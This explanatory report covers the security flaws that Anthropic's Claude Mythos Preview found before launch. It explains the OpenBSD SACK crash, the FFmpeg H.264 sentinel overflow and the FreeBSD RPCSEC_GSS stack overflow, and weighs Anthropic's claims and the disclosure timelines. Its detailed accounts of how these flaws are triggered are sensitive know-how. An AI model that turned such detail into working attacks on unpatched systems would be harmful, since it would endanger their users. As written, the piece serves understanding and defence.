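# Zero-day vulnerabilities disclosed at the launch of Claude Mythos Preview

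## What Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to make it generally available because of its ability to find security flaws in software. Over several weeks, Anthropic's staff had used the model to search widely used programs for flaws unknown to their developers, and the company said it had found thousands. Some had gone unnoticed for decades. Anthropic described a few in detail and withheld details of the rest until the developers could fix them.

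Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), set out who would get the model. A technical launch post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), explained how the company's Frontier Red Team, which probes its models for dangerous abilities, had searched for vulnerabilities and what it had found. In the *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic attributed its decision on release largely to the model's cybersecurity skills. A footnote added that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for catastrophic risks, had not required the decision. Staff had been using an early version since 24 February.

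Selected organisations got access to the model through Project Glasswing. Eleven partners joined at launch: the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Participants could use the model only for cybersecurity work, which in practice meant finding and fixing vulnerabilities in their own code and the open-source code they rely on. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and a public report within 90 days. It argued that others would soon have models this capable, so the people who look after important software needed a head start.

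That head start was short. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the public (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026).

### The wording of the claims

Anthropic wrote in the announcement that Mythos Preview "has already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", with "some in every major operating system and web browser". But in the launch post, Carlini and colleagues could not say for certain that all of these deserved a high or critical rating, because human reviewers had checked only 198 reports and the larger figure depends on the rest being similar.

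Anthropic did not list the operating systems and browsers it counts as major. Near the top of the post, it says the model found and exploited flaws in every major operating system. After the section on Linux, it narrows the claim to exploits for flaws in "most other major operating systems". It gave no technical details for browsers because no fixes existed yet.

The other much-repeated figure is Carlini and colleagues' statement that "over 99% of the vulnerabilities we've found have not yet been patched." Later in the same post, they wrote that fewer than 1% of "potential vulnerabilities" had been fully patched. The word "potential" changes the meaning considerably, because most of what the model had reported by then was still a candidate, meaning a reported flaw that no person had checked. The 99% therefore includes both real flaws awaiting a fix and reports that no developer had yet seen,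 which makes it a poor measure of how fast developers work. Carlini and colleagues themselves blamed the low patch rate on the length of their own checking process.

### The terms

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker can exploit, according to *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with the National Security Agency and partner bodies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the software's developers do not know about when somebody finds it. Once the flaw is public, it is called an N-day vulnerability. N-days usually have a patch, but machines that have not been updated remain vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues consider N-days more dangerous than zero-days in some ways,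 because attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw.

An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw to do something the system should forbid. Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are separate skills, and the launch post reports the sharpest contrast between models in exploit writing. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model, turned known flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a rerun of the experiment. Both models worked against a test version without the browser's outer defences, so neither result is equivalent to breaking into a real user's Firefox.

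Most of the flaws in the launch post are memory-safety bugs. Operating systems and browsers consist largely of code in languages such as C and C++, which allow a faulty program to read or write memory outside its proper bounds. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on these bugs partly because they are easy to confirm with a tool that detects the illegal access as the program runs. No such test exists for logic bugs, where the code departs from its intended rules without touching forbidden memory, and the team acknowledged that it could not confirm those with the same near-certainty.

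The flaws differ in what they let an attacker do. Denial of service means crashing a system or otherwise making it unavailable. Remote code execution is worse, since the attacker runs commands of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. In privilege escalation, a person or program with ordinary rights gains rights that the system reserves for others, in the extreme case "root", which is complete control.

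Security teams commonly grade flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. According to *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, a score of 0.1 to 3.9 is low in the system's current versions, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical. *Vulnerability Metrics* also says that the score does not measure risk. A critical flaw in a program that hardly anyone uses may matter less than a medium one in a program on every phone. When a developer publishes a flaw without any details, the database's staff assume the worst and give it 10.0.

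Anthropic uses the same four words more loosely. *About this dashboard* (2026), the glossary to Anthropic's public page of disclosure totals, defines severity as the assessor's rating of impact. It separates the ratings of three assessors: Claude, an outside security firm, and the maintainer (the person or team responsible for an open-source project). On launch day, almost all the ratings behind the "thousands" figure were Claude's.

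A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Its number begins with a year, as in CVE-2026-4747, the FreeBSD flaw in the launch post. Projects sometimes fix flaws without public notice, so a count of CVE records can miss fixes.

### From private report to installed fix

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately and publishing the details only after a fix or an agreed deadline. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the process into six successive phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

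Suppose a researcher notices that a free photo-viewing library crashes when it opens a certain malformed picture. On 1 March she sends the project a private report with a summary and a sample file. CISA and its partners suggest acknowledging such a report within two or three business days. A maintainer must then reproduce the crash, decide whether it is a security flaw, judge how serious it is and prioritize it against the project's other work. In this case the flaw is serious, so the maintainer writes a fix, looks for the same mistake elsewhere in the code, and sends the patch to the researcher, who confirms that it works. On 21 March the project releases a corrected version with a CVE record and an advisory, a public notice telling users which versions have the flaw and what to do.

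The FreeBSD Project's *FreeBSD Security Advisory FreeBSD-SA-26:08.rpcsec_gss* (2026) lists the affected versions and the cause and worst effect of the vulnerability. It states that no workaround exists, gives the commands for updating, and credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". Administrators have to install the update and restart the machine.

Installation is the stage the maintainer controls least. The project fixes the imaginary flaw on 21 March, but dozens of other products may include the library, and each has to adopt the new version and ship its own update. Meanwhile, anyone can compare the old code with the new. Carlini and colleagues tested how much that helps an attacker. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws. It picked 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of those.

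Deadlines prevent a report from going unanswered indefinitely. A May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes the convention Anthropic followed in April: details are published 90 days after the report, or about 45 days after a patch if that is sooner. For the photo library, that date is about 5 May, but it would have been 30 May if the maintainer had never replied. For its own withheld findings, Anthropic set an outer limit of 90 plus 45 days from the report, which would be 14 July in this example.

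CISA and its partners point out that keeping a flaw secret for a long time is also risky, because an attacker may find it independently and every extra person who knows about it can leak it. Anthropic has since shortened its disclosure timetable. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it aims to share details after 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others, or when a patch is released if that comes first. The new limits apply only to reports from 1 January 2027 onwards, so those from the launch period stay under the old 90-day rule.

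### How the search worked

Anthropic's method needed little human direction until late in the process. The team placed a copy of the program and its source code in an isolated environment without internet access and gave the model a short request to find a security flaw. The model read the code, identified a possible flaw, ran the program to test it, and either reported nothing or wrote up a candidate with an input that demonstrated the fault. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different parts of the code, starting with those most likely to contain flaws. A fresh copy then assessed whether each candidate was real and worth pursuing, which filtered out real but trivial bugs. Finally, the team sorted the candidates, and professional reviewers validated the most severe before anyone contacted a maintainer. A candidate that passed this review is a confirmed finding. The human review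 provides most of the evidence that a finding is real, since a model checking another copy's work may well miss the same errors.

### The named findings

The launch post cites flaws in four pieces of software as its public evidence. OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for security, common in firewalls and routers. FFmpeg is a library that nearly every major video service relies on. FreeBSD is another operating system, and its flaw was in the code that serves files over a network. Linux is the kernel, or core, of the operating system on most of the world's servers.

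| Software | Age of the flaw | Worst effect stated | Status on 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 27 years | Denial of service: a remote attacker can crash the machine | Patch available since 25 March |
| FFmpeg | 16 years | Crash; a working exploit would be hard to build | Patch available, according to Anthropic |
| FreeBSD | 17 years | Remote code execution with full control of the server | Patch available since 26 March; CVE-2026-4747 |
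| Linux kernel (several flaws in combination) | Not stated | Privilege escalation from ordinary user to full control | Mixed: some patches recent, other flaws still open |

The dates for OpenBSD and FreeBSD come from the projects themselves. OpenBSD (2026) wrote in a one-line notice attached to its patch that invalid network packets "could crash the kernel". Both flaws had therefore been public for nearly two weeks by launch day, which made them N-days. The FreeBSD Project and Anthropic differ on whether the attacker needs to log in first, which affects severity.

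Anthropic wrote in its announcement that maintainers had patched all three of its examples, including a Linux exploit chain. But in the launch post, Carlini and colleagues described most of their Linux exploits as unpatched or only recently patched. The statements can both be true if the announcement referred to one of the nearly a dozen chains the team had built, but Anthropic did not identify which.

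These cases are no random sample. Anthropic chose them, and could choose only among flaws that already had fixes. Carlini and colleagues add that the exploits they could discuss were the simplest ones, which outsiders had no means of checking in April. For everything beyond the named cases, the evidence is of several kinds and uneven strength:

- Published cases let anyone read the faulty code beside its patch. They are the firmest evidence available, and there are few of them.
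- Some withheld findings have a hash commitment, a published digital fingerprint of a secret document that lets anyone check later that the document existed unchanged. Carlini and colleagues concede that the file behind a hash could be empty, so the proof of content comes only when they open it.
- Estimates from samples take the share of candidates that reviewers confirmed and apply it to the rest. They are only as good as the resemblance between the two groups.
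- Vendors' reports come from companies that know their own code well. Many of those companies also received the model through Glasswing.
- Patch records show what developers thought worth fixing. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had counted 5,087 reported flaws in open-source projects and knew of patches for 629.
- Maintainers' accounts describe the reports from the receiving end. Some maintainers, Anthropic acknowledged in May, had asked it to slow down.
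- Outside tests, such as those of Britain's AI Security Institute, measure what the model can do under controlled conditions. They seldom bear on whether a particular withheld finding is real.
- Records of attacks show whether anyone has used these flaws to do harm. A missing record is weak reassurance, because victims do not always notice an intrusion or report it.

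## Published cases: the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw and the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw

The OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws are the mildest of those Anthropic named, since both lead to crashes rather than control of a machine. They also have the longest histories.

### How selective acknowledgement works

Much of the data on the internet travels by TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol. TCP numbers the bytes so that the receiving computer can put them in order and detect gaps. The receiver sends acknowledgements of what has arrived. Under the original rules, an acknowledgement could indicate only the point up to which every byte had arrived.

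Suppose an OpenBSD server sends bytes 1 to 100 to a laptop, and bytes 41 to 60 get lost on the way. The laptop has 1 to 40 and 61 to 100, but it can acknowledge only the first 40. The server therefore sends everything from 41 onwards again, including 40 bytes that the laptop already has. Selective acknowledgement (SACK), an extension to TCP proposed in October 1996, lets the laptop report that it also has bytes 61 to 100, so the server resends only the missing 20.

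OpenBSD added SACK in 1998. As Carlini and colleagues explain, its kernel keeps a list of "holes", ranges of bytes that it has sent but the other side has not confirmed. In the example, the list holds one hole, 41 to 60. When a new acknowledgement arrives, the kernel goes through the list and shrinks or deletes the holes that the laptop has filled. If the acknowledgement reveals another gap further on, the kernel adds a hole at the end of the list.

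All of this relies on numbers from the other computer, which may be faulty or hostile, so the kernel has to check the numbers before acting on them.

### What went wrong in OpenBSD

OpenBSD's code checked that each acknowledged range ended within the data the server had sent, but it never checked where the range started. On its own, this did no harm, because acknowledging a range that starts before the first byte has the same effect as acknowledging one that starts at the first byte.

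The second mistake was in the step that attaches a new hole to the last one on the list. If the same acknowledgement had just deleted the only hole, the list was empty. The kernel then tried to write through a null pointer, which refers to nothing, and the machine crashed.

The original programmers had considered this case and ruled it out. In a comment there, visible in OpenBSD's patch, they described the last hole with the words "and it's not NULL". Their reasoning was sound for ordinary numbers. An acknowledgement deletes the hole only if its range starts at or before the hole, and adds a new hole only if its range starts after the highest byte acknowledged so far. That byte lies beyond the existing hole, so no ordinary number can meet both conditions.

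TCP sequence numbers have only 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion they wrap round to zero, like the hours on a clock. To decide which of two numbers comes first, OpenBSD subtracted one from the other and checked the sign of the result, which is like going the shorter way round the dial. This works for numbers that are close together, and correctly puts 11 o'clock before 1 o'clock. It fails when the numbers are about half the range apart. Half past six is five and a half hours before twelve and five and a half hours after one, so the rule puts it both before twelve and after one, even though twelve comes before one.

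Genuine TCP sequence numbers are never that far apart. But the code did not check the start of the range, so an attacker could supply a start that far away and trigger the supposedly impossible case. Crashing the machine required both mistakes.

### The fix and its dates

The fix adds two lines and changes one. The kernel now ignores any range that starts before the oldest byte still awaiting acknowledgement. It also checks that a last hole exists before attaching another to it, which would prevent the crash even if someone found a different way to empty the list. OpenBSD kept the old comment directly below this check, which makes the comment accurate.

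OpenBSD's records give several dates for the fix. The changed file is dated 19 March 2026. In *OpenBSD Errata*, the OpenBSD developer bluhm (2026) announced patches for releases 7.7 and 7.8 in a notice headed 21 March but dated 20 March. The patch files for both releases are headed 25 March. The announcement also covered a fix to the expat library, which OpenBSD lists under 21 March. None of these notices explains the later date on the SACK patch files.

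The fix came 17 or 13 days before Anthropic's launch, depending on which date is used. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model only since 24 February, so the search, the report and OpenBSD's fix all took place within the 23 days to 19 March.

Anthropic usually waited about 45 days after a patch before publishing details, but OpenBSD users had less time. Plura points out in *OpenBSD 7.9*, an article for the German technology site heise, that anyone who installed updates with OpenBSD's own tool was protected by 25 March. Machines that had not been updated by 7 April still had the flaw when Anthropic explained it in full. The shorter gap mattered less than it might have, because the patch had already pointed to both mistakes.

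### How serious the crash was

Carlini and colleagues wrote that an attacker could repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, "potentially bringing down corporate networks or core internet services". OpenBSD filed the patch as a "reliability fix", although it has a separate label for security fixes. Plura questioned whether the flaw was as dramatic as Anthropic had presented it, and thought the crash had probably never occurred in practice.

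The reliability label is weaker evidence against Anthropic than it looks, because OpenBSD often uses it for flaws that an attacker can trigger. OpenBSD's patch list for release 7.7 also gives that label to the expat fix, though the fix deals with denial of service and cites three CVE records. OpenBSD used the label again in April for a fix to a program that a malicious server could crash, and in October for a fix to a crash that a malicious peer could cause in isakmpd, which sets up encrypted connections. On the same day as the isakmpd fix, OpenBSD labelled its fix for a kernel heap overflow, in which data spills over into neighbouring memory, as a security fix.

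OpenBSD generally seems to reserve "security" for flaws that might let an attacker do more than stop a program or a machine, though it is not perfectly consistent. It classes a 4 April fix to a related program, iked, as a security fix, and that fix covers a null pointer error among others.

That would also explain why the project kept its well-known boast of "only two remote holes in the default install" in some 30 years. Plura repeats it for release 7.9, which came out after the launch. OpenBSD says in its list of changes for that release that the kernel now ignores SACK packets with invalid numbers "to prevent potential kernel crash". An article on Blizine (2026) likewise calls the flaw a real problem that "doesn't let anyone in".

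Plura's doubt about whether the crash ever happened is plausible, since normal traffic never contains such numbers, and a flaw that kept crashing servers by accident would probably not have lasted 27 years. The flaw had therefore probably done little harm before March 2026. That is not a good reason to leave a machine unpatched afterwards, because an attacker would produce the numbers on purpose. Plura himself compares the flaw to the "Ping of Death" of the 1990s, an attack that crashed computers with malformed packets.

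An older flaw in the same part of OpenBSD gives a better idea of how severe this one is. In 2019 the security company Check Point reported that an attacker could keep lengthening the list of holes, so that the kernel spent more and more time searching it. OpenBSD's notice (tj, 2019, *OpenBSD Errata*) warned that this could "possibly slow down the system temporarily". Yet Tenable's *CVE-2019-8460* (2019) rates the flaw 7.5 (high) under version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, though 5 (medium) under the older version 2.

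The higher score assumes the attacker can act over a network without logging in and the target becomes completely unavailable. A crash fits that description at least as well as a slowdown. By the same reasoning, the 2026 flaw would probably be rated "high" but not "critical". OpenBSD's patch cites no CVE record for it.

Anthropic's statements about corporate networks and core internet services need more qualification. The faulty code handles connections in which the OpenBSD machine itself takes part. A firewall that only forwards other computers' traffic would not normally run it, and firewalls are among OpenBSD's most common uses. The size of a possible outage therefore depends on how many important machines accepted connections from strangers, which Carlini and colleagues do not estimate. The patch supports their claim of a remote crash but is not evidence for the wider outage, which they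 described only as a possibility.

### What the OpenBSD search cost

Carlini and colleagues ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total. The SACK flaw was the most critical finding, and the runs produced several dozen others. The run that found the SACK flaw cost less than $50.

The $50 figure covers only the successful run out of a thousand, so it understates the cost of finding the flaw. Carlini and colleagues say that the number only makes sense in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

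The $20,000 in computing time paid for several dozen findings, so attributing all of it to one flaw is a mistake. Plura comes close to doing this by writing that an AI found the vulnerability for that amount. Spread evenly, the sum comes to a few hundred dollars per finding, but this average is uncertain because Carlini and colleagues do not say how many of the other findings a person had confirmed or how many were serious. The sum also covers only the model's runs, not the time people spent checking the reports, passing them on and fixing the code.

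Even so, $20,000 is a modest price for a thorough search of an operating system. An attacker with a comparable model would pay the same and could skip the checking and reporting.

### How FFmpeg confused a real number with a reserved one

The FFmpeg flaw is in the code that decodes H.264, one of the most popular formats for compressed video. H.264 divides each frame into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, called macroblocks, and groups the macroblocks into slices. Compression can leave visible edges between macroblocks, so the decoder runs a filter to smooth them. For some macroblocks, the filter needs pixels from the neighboring macroblock, but it may use them only if both macroblocks belong to the same slice.

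FFmpeg uses a table to record the number of the slice that owns each position in the frame. Until a slice claims a position, the position's entry holds a sentinel, a reserved number that means "no owner". FFmpeg's sentinel was 65,535, the largest number that fits in an entry.

A theatre cloakroom could work in the same way. The attendant writes each guest's ticket number beside a hook, and writes 99 beside the free hooks. This works until a guest gets ticket 99 and every free hook is recorded as theirs.

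In FFmpeg, the table could only hold slice numbers up to a maximum, but the counter that assigned them had no such limit. Ordinary video never exposed the mismatch because it uses only a handful of slices per frame. An attacker could make a frame with so many slices that one of them received the reserved number. According to the note accompanying the correction (FFmpeg, 2026), each row of the table has a spare entry that no slice owns, so that entry always holds the reserved number. When the decoder compared the slice's number with the spare entry, the two matched, so it treated a nonexistent neighbour as real and wrote data outside the allocated memory.

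The correction makes the decoder reject any slice whose number reaches the reserved value.

The flaw is usually described as 16 years old, counting from a reorganisation of the code in 2010, but the design mistake behind it is 23 years old. The reserved number dates from 2003, when FFmpeg first added its H.264 decoder. According to Carlini and colleagues, it was then a bug but not yet a vulnerability. After the 2010 change, the bug could lead to a write outside the permitted memory.

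Carlini and colleagues did not consider the FFmpeg flaw critical because an attacker could write only a few bytes in the wrong place, which they thought would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The remaining risk is a crash that affects less than the one in OpenBSD, since it stops only the program decoding the video.

### Why years of testing missed both flaws

FFmpeg is among the most heavily tested programs. Much of the testing is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program millions of randomly generated files and checks for crashes. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem.

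That number is less surprising than it sounds, because a tool can run a line of code any number of times without creating the one condition under which it fails. FFmpeg's flaw required a single frame with tens of thousands of slices, which a random change to an ordinary video file is very unlikely to produce. Random testing was just as unlikely to find OpenBSD's flaw, which required a sequence number about half the number range away from the expected values while the list contained exactly one hole. Someone reading the code has a better chance of finding either flaw, because OpenBSD's missing check on the start of a range and FFmpeg's counter that can exceed what its table can store are both visible there.

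Researchers at Check Point had also read the OpenBSD function that contained the SACK flaw, and described how its list of holes could grow too long. They reported that problem, but the flaw, which dated from 1998, remained in the code for almost seven more years.

Carlini and colleagues go further and write that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the FFmpeg flaw since 2010. The public record supports the slightly weaker claim that nobody had reported it and FFmpeg had not fixed it. Someone may have found either flaw without reporting it. The two cases also don't show whether other models could have found the same flaws.

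Fuzzing was still useful, too. FFmpeg added the H.264 fix to its version 8.1 branch on 15 March 2026, in a batch of eleven changes. Four of the others fixed bugs credited to continuous fuzzing. Several more came from individual researchers, and Google's automated patching tool CodeMender helped write one. Most of these changes also dealt with memory errors. Fixing the flaw that Anthropic showcased was routine for FFmpeg, and the flaw was remarkable mainly for its age and how it was found.

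### What FFmpeg fixed and how it reacted

The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000, so each run cost about as much as in OpenBSD. Besides the H.264 flaw, the search found others in the code for H.264, for the newer formats H.265 and AV1, and elsewhere. Because they used a tool that detects illegal memory access, Carlini and colleagues had not yet encountered a false positive, but the tool does not measure how much damage an attacker could do with an error.

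Carlini and colleagues also say that FFmpeg 8.1 contains fixes for three of these vulnerabilities, which they do not name. The wording suggests that these three are in addition to the H.264 flaw. FFmpeg's log lists Nicholas Carlini as both the finder of the H.264 flaw and the author of the fix. Neither Claude nor Anthropic appears in the log, so a search for the model's name would miss the best-known FFmpeg flaw that the model found. The H.264 fix is easy to confirm, but Anthropic is the only source for the claim about the other three.

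FFmpeg's public reaction was friendly, and it praised Anthropic for sending patches, which save maintainers work in a way that a report alone does not. According to PiunikaWeb, the project's X account said that many companies talk about supporting open source and few follow up with code, and then said of Anthropic that "there are real patches they sent". When a user asked why the project was not annoyed about sloppy AI contributions, it replied, "Because the patches appear to be written by humans."

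The fix took longer to reach some other versions of FFmpeg. The project maintains several release branches so that users of older versions can get fixes without moving to the newest one. FFmpeg copied the H.264 fix into another branch on 4 May and into one more on 5 May, four weeks after Anthropic published its explanation. "Patch available" was accurate on launch day for people on version 8.1, but not for everyone who depended on the project.

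FFmpeg also changed how it gives credit. On 29 May, it fixed a memory error in its decoder for another video format, APV, and this time named Claude as the finder. The entry also credits "Anthropic agents". One person had verified and reported the flaw on 20 May, and the security firm Ada Logics had validated and reported it on 26 May, so FFmpeg had to handle two reports for one fix.

### How typical the two cases are

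Both flaws were almost certainly real, since OpenBSD and FFmpeg changed their code to remove them. The age of the code is also well documented, and nobody is known to have reported either flaw before. But Anthropic chose these two for publication, and they compare very differently with its other findings.

The OpenBSD SACK flaw was the most critical finding from a thousand runs. According to Anthropic, the several dozen other findings from that search were less critical, so the SACK flaw is not typical of the results.

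The FFmpeg example may be biased in the opposite direction. Anthropic chose a flaw it did not consider critical, and has since published at least one that looks more serious. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SC8JK49A* describes an overflow that Mythos Preview also found in FFmpeg's decoder for the Dirac format. Claude rated the overflow critical, and an outside security firm rated it high. The page shows no rating from FFmpeg.

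A broader test in the launch post gives some idea of how severe Mythos Preview's findings usually are. Most of the crashes it caused were mild, but a few were worse than anything in the two published cases. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects, making one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 points where a program takes in data. It grades the worst crash from each attempt on a five-level scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, a handful at the next two, and ten at the top level, which means complete control over what the program does next.

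Those figures come from a benchmark that a machine can grade and exclude flaws that do not cause a crash, so they cannot be applied to the reports that Anthropic was withholding in April. Two hand-picked successes cannot establish a true positive rate for those reports either, because that requires knowing how many similar reports had turned out to be wrong.

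## Published case: the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw

The FreeBSD flaw is more serious than the ones in OpenBSD and FFmpeg because an attacker can use it to take over a machine, not just crash it. It was the only zero-day for which Carlini and colleagues described a working exploit in detail at launch.

### How a signature check went wrong

A FreeBSD machine can act as a file server using the Network File System (NFS), which lets other computers open and save files on it as if the files were on their own disks. To identify users, many organisations use Kerberos, a login system in which a central server issues each user a "ticket" that other machines accept as proof of identity. A FreeBSD component called RPCSEC_GSS lets an NFS server accept Kerberos logins and encrypt the traffic. In the kernel, this component is a separate module, kgssapi.ko, which not every machine loads.

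RPCSEC_GSS checks a signature in each data packet it receives. To do so, it copies part of the packet into a buffer, a fixed-size space in memory. According to the FreeBSD Project's advisory, the routine never checked that the buffer was big enough. The sender decides how long the data is. In *rpcsec_gss*, the note accompanying the fix, Johnston (2026) put the maximum at 400 bytes, "much larger than the provided space".

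The FreeBSD server copies the sender's details into a small buffer on the stack, where the kernel keeps temporary data next to a record of which code to return to. If the details are too long for the buffer, they can overwrite that record with data the attacker chooses. This can give the attacker control of the kernel and with it the whole machine. The copying happens before the server verifies the signature, so the attacker can use a forged one.

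Johnston's fix checks that the data will fit in the buffer before copying it. If the data is too long, the server refuses the message and stops trusting that client's session. Johnston added the same check to the copy of the routine in FreeBSD's library for ordinary programs. Carlini had suggested making the buffer larger instead.

### A near-twin from 2007

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology had fixed almost the same mistake in its Kerberos software nearly two decades earlier. MIT (2007) warned that the software's signature check copied up to 400 bytes into a 128-byte buffer and that an attacker did not need to log in. It scored the flaw 10 out of 10 under version 2 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The fix was again a length check, but the original patch still let through 32 bytes too many, and MIT corrected it a day later.

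The two routines almost certainly have a common origin. In both patches, the neighbouring code rebuilds the message header in the same steps, under a nearly identical comment. A related file in FreeBSD's component, part of the change titled *Implement support for RPCSEC_GSS authentication to both the NFS client*, has a University of Michigan copyright notice from 2000. MIT thanked an engineer from that university, among others, for helping to correct its patch. FreeBSD added its kernel version without the length check in November 2008, more than a year after MIT's fix.

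The security blog post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (flyingpenguin, 2026) concludes that Mythos Preview had the 2007 fix in its training data and that its discovery was "just retrieval". The post gives no evidence of what the model was trained on or how it recognised the flaw. Still, the 2007 case weakens the argument, made by Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic, that finding a zero-day must be a genuine discovery because an unknown flaw cannot have been in the training data. A closely related flaw and its fix had been public for 18 years, and the model may have learned the pattern from them. It would still have had to notice the pattern in FreeBSD, where nobody is known to have reported it in 17 years.

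### From the report to the patch

Carlini reported the flaw on 19 March 2026 and FreeBSD acknowledged it the same day, according to *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, the flaw's entry in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. The entry includes Carlini's email, in which he told FreeBSD that he had found the flaw with a language model but had checked it himself and reproduced the whole attack on a fresh machine. He wrote that he was "like 99% sure" but still uneasy, because such a plain mistake "feels like something that would have been caught".

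Johnston wrote the fix on 24 March. FreeBSD reserved a CVE number less than two hours later, according to MITRE's official catalogue entry, *Remote code execution via RPCSEC_GSS packet validation* (2026). FreeBSD released the patched versions and the advisory on 26 March, a week after the report. Anthropic gives 25 March as the patch date, probably because it was still the evening of the 25th in California. Anthropic published the launch post on 7 April and opened the full ledger entry on 2 June.

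The ledger also lists a hash commitment for this report, dated 20 March. But the file that Anthropic revealed contains a creation date of 14 May, and a file's hash cannot be older than its contents, so the hash is not evidence of what Anthropic knew in March. FreeBSD's own records do provide such evidence, because Johnston's note names Carlini as the person who reported the flaw.

### Which machines were vulnerable

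The flaw affected every supported version of FreeBSD. The first releases with the fix are 13.5-RELEASE-p11, 14.3-RELEASE-p10, 14.4-RELEASE-p1 and 15.0-RELEASE-p5. FreeBSD also fixed the development branches stable/13, stable/14 and stable/15.

A FreeBSD kernel is vulnerable only if it has loaded kgssapi.ko. Carlini mentioned this condition in his email and called the module "non-standard". He and his colleagues omitted the condition from the launch post, where they wrote that the flaw "allows anyone to gain root on a machine running NFS". That claim is too broad, because an NFS server that does not use Kerberos may never have loaded the module. Neither FreeBSD nor Anthropic estimated how many servers have loaded it.

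Programs outside the kernel are at risk if they use the library copy of the routine and accept requests over the network. The FreeBSD Project knew of no such program in its base system, though users may have installed one.

### Whether an attacker has to log in

Carlini and colleagues wrote that the flaw gives an attacker complete control of the server, "starting from an unauthenticated user anywhere on the internet". The FreeBSD Project wrote in its advisory that a client can trigger the overflow without logging in, but in the next paragraph it wrote that code execution in the kernel is possible "by an authenticated user" who can send packets to the NFS server. These statements are hard to reconcile, since the overflow is what gives the attacker control. For the library copy, which had the same mistake, the Project mentioned no login and warned of attacks "from any client able to send it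 packets".

Most of the other evidence supports Anthropic. Johnston, who wrote the fix, said in his note that the flaw lets "an unauthenticated user" trigger the overflow and run code remotely. Carlini told FreeBSD he had tested the complete attack from a separate machine, without an account on the target.

Anthropic is probably right that the attack requires no login. The main evidence against this comes from the security firm Calif, which built its own exploit after the patch. Ryan A. (2026), in *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell (CVE-2026-4747)*, wrote that an attacker needs a valid Kerberos ticket, though any user's ticket will do. But Calif had started from FreeBSD's advisory and set up a test system with Kerberos, so its success shows that the attack works with a ticket, not that it requires one.

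Neither side seems to have publicly resolved the disagreement. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-4747* (2026), which tracks changes to the CVE record, lists no changes to the description after its publication on 26 March. Anthropic still called the flaw "unauthenticated" when it opened the ledger entry in June.

Although the attack needs no login, it works from "anywhere on the internet" only against servers that can be reached from the internet. Organisations often keep file servers behind a firewall, where an attacker would first need access to the internal network.

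The disagreement also affects the severity score. CISA, which supplied the score in MITRE's record, rated the flaw 8.8, or high. It assumed that the attacker needs the "low" privileges of an ordinary user, which matches the advisory's phrase about an authenticated user. If the attacker needs no privileges, the score would be 9.8, or critical, with the other inputs unchanged.

Cybersecurity Help's *#VU124681 Stack-based buffer overflow in FreeBSD* (2026), an entry in a commercial database, instead assumes that an attacker needs no privileges. It uses the newer version 4 of the scoring system and also labels the risk "high". Anthropic's ledger shows "high" ratings from both Claude and the maintainer, and no rating from an outside security firm.

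### What "fully autonomously" meant

Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview found and exploited the flaw "fully autonomously", by which they meant that no human was involved after the initial request. They used the same setup as for OpenBSD but also told the model to write exploits, so that they could report the most severe flaws first. After several hours and hundreds of kernel files, the model produced a working exploit.

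Carlini described the human part in more detail in emails that flyingpenguin summarised on 21 April. He had written the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, adapted it from Linux to FreeBSD, and built a FreeBSD system for testing. Mythos Preview found the flaw there and ranked it as the most severe. Carlini then started the model in a second scaffold for writing exploits, where it worked without help. He also checked the result and wrote to FreeBSD himself. A person therefore chose the target and started both stages, whereas the launch post reads as if there had been a single run.

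The blogger objects that most readers would take "fully autonomously" to mean the model had started from nothing. The phrase does invite that reading, but Carlini and colleagues defined it where they used it and described their scaffold earlier in the same post. Only Anthropic has vouched for how little help the model received, which is a bigger limitation. Others have confirmed the flaw itself, as FreeBSD fixed it and Calif exploited it independently.

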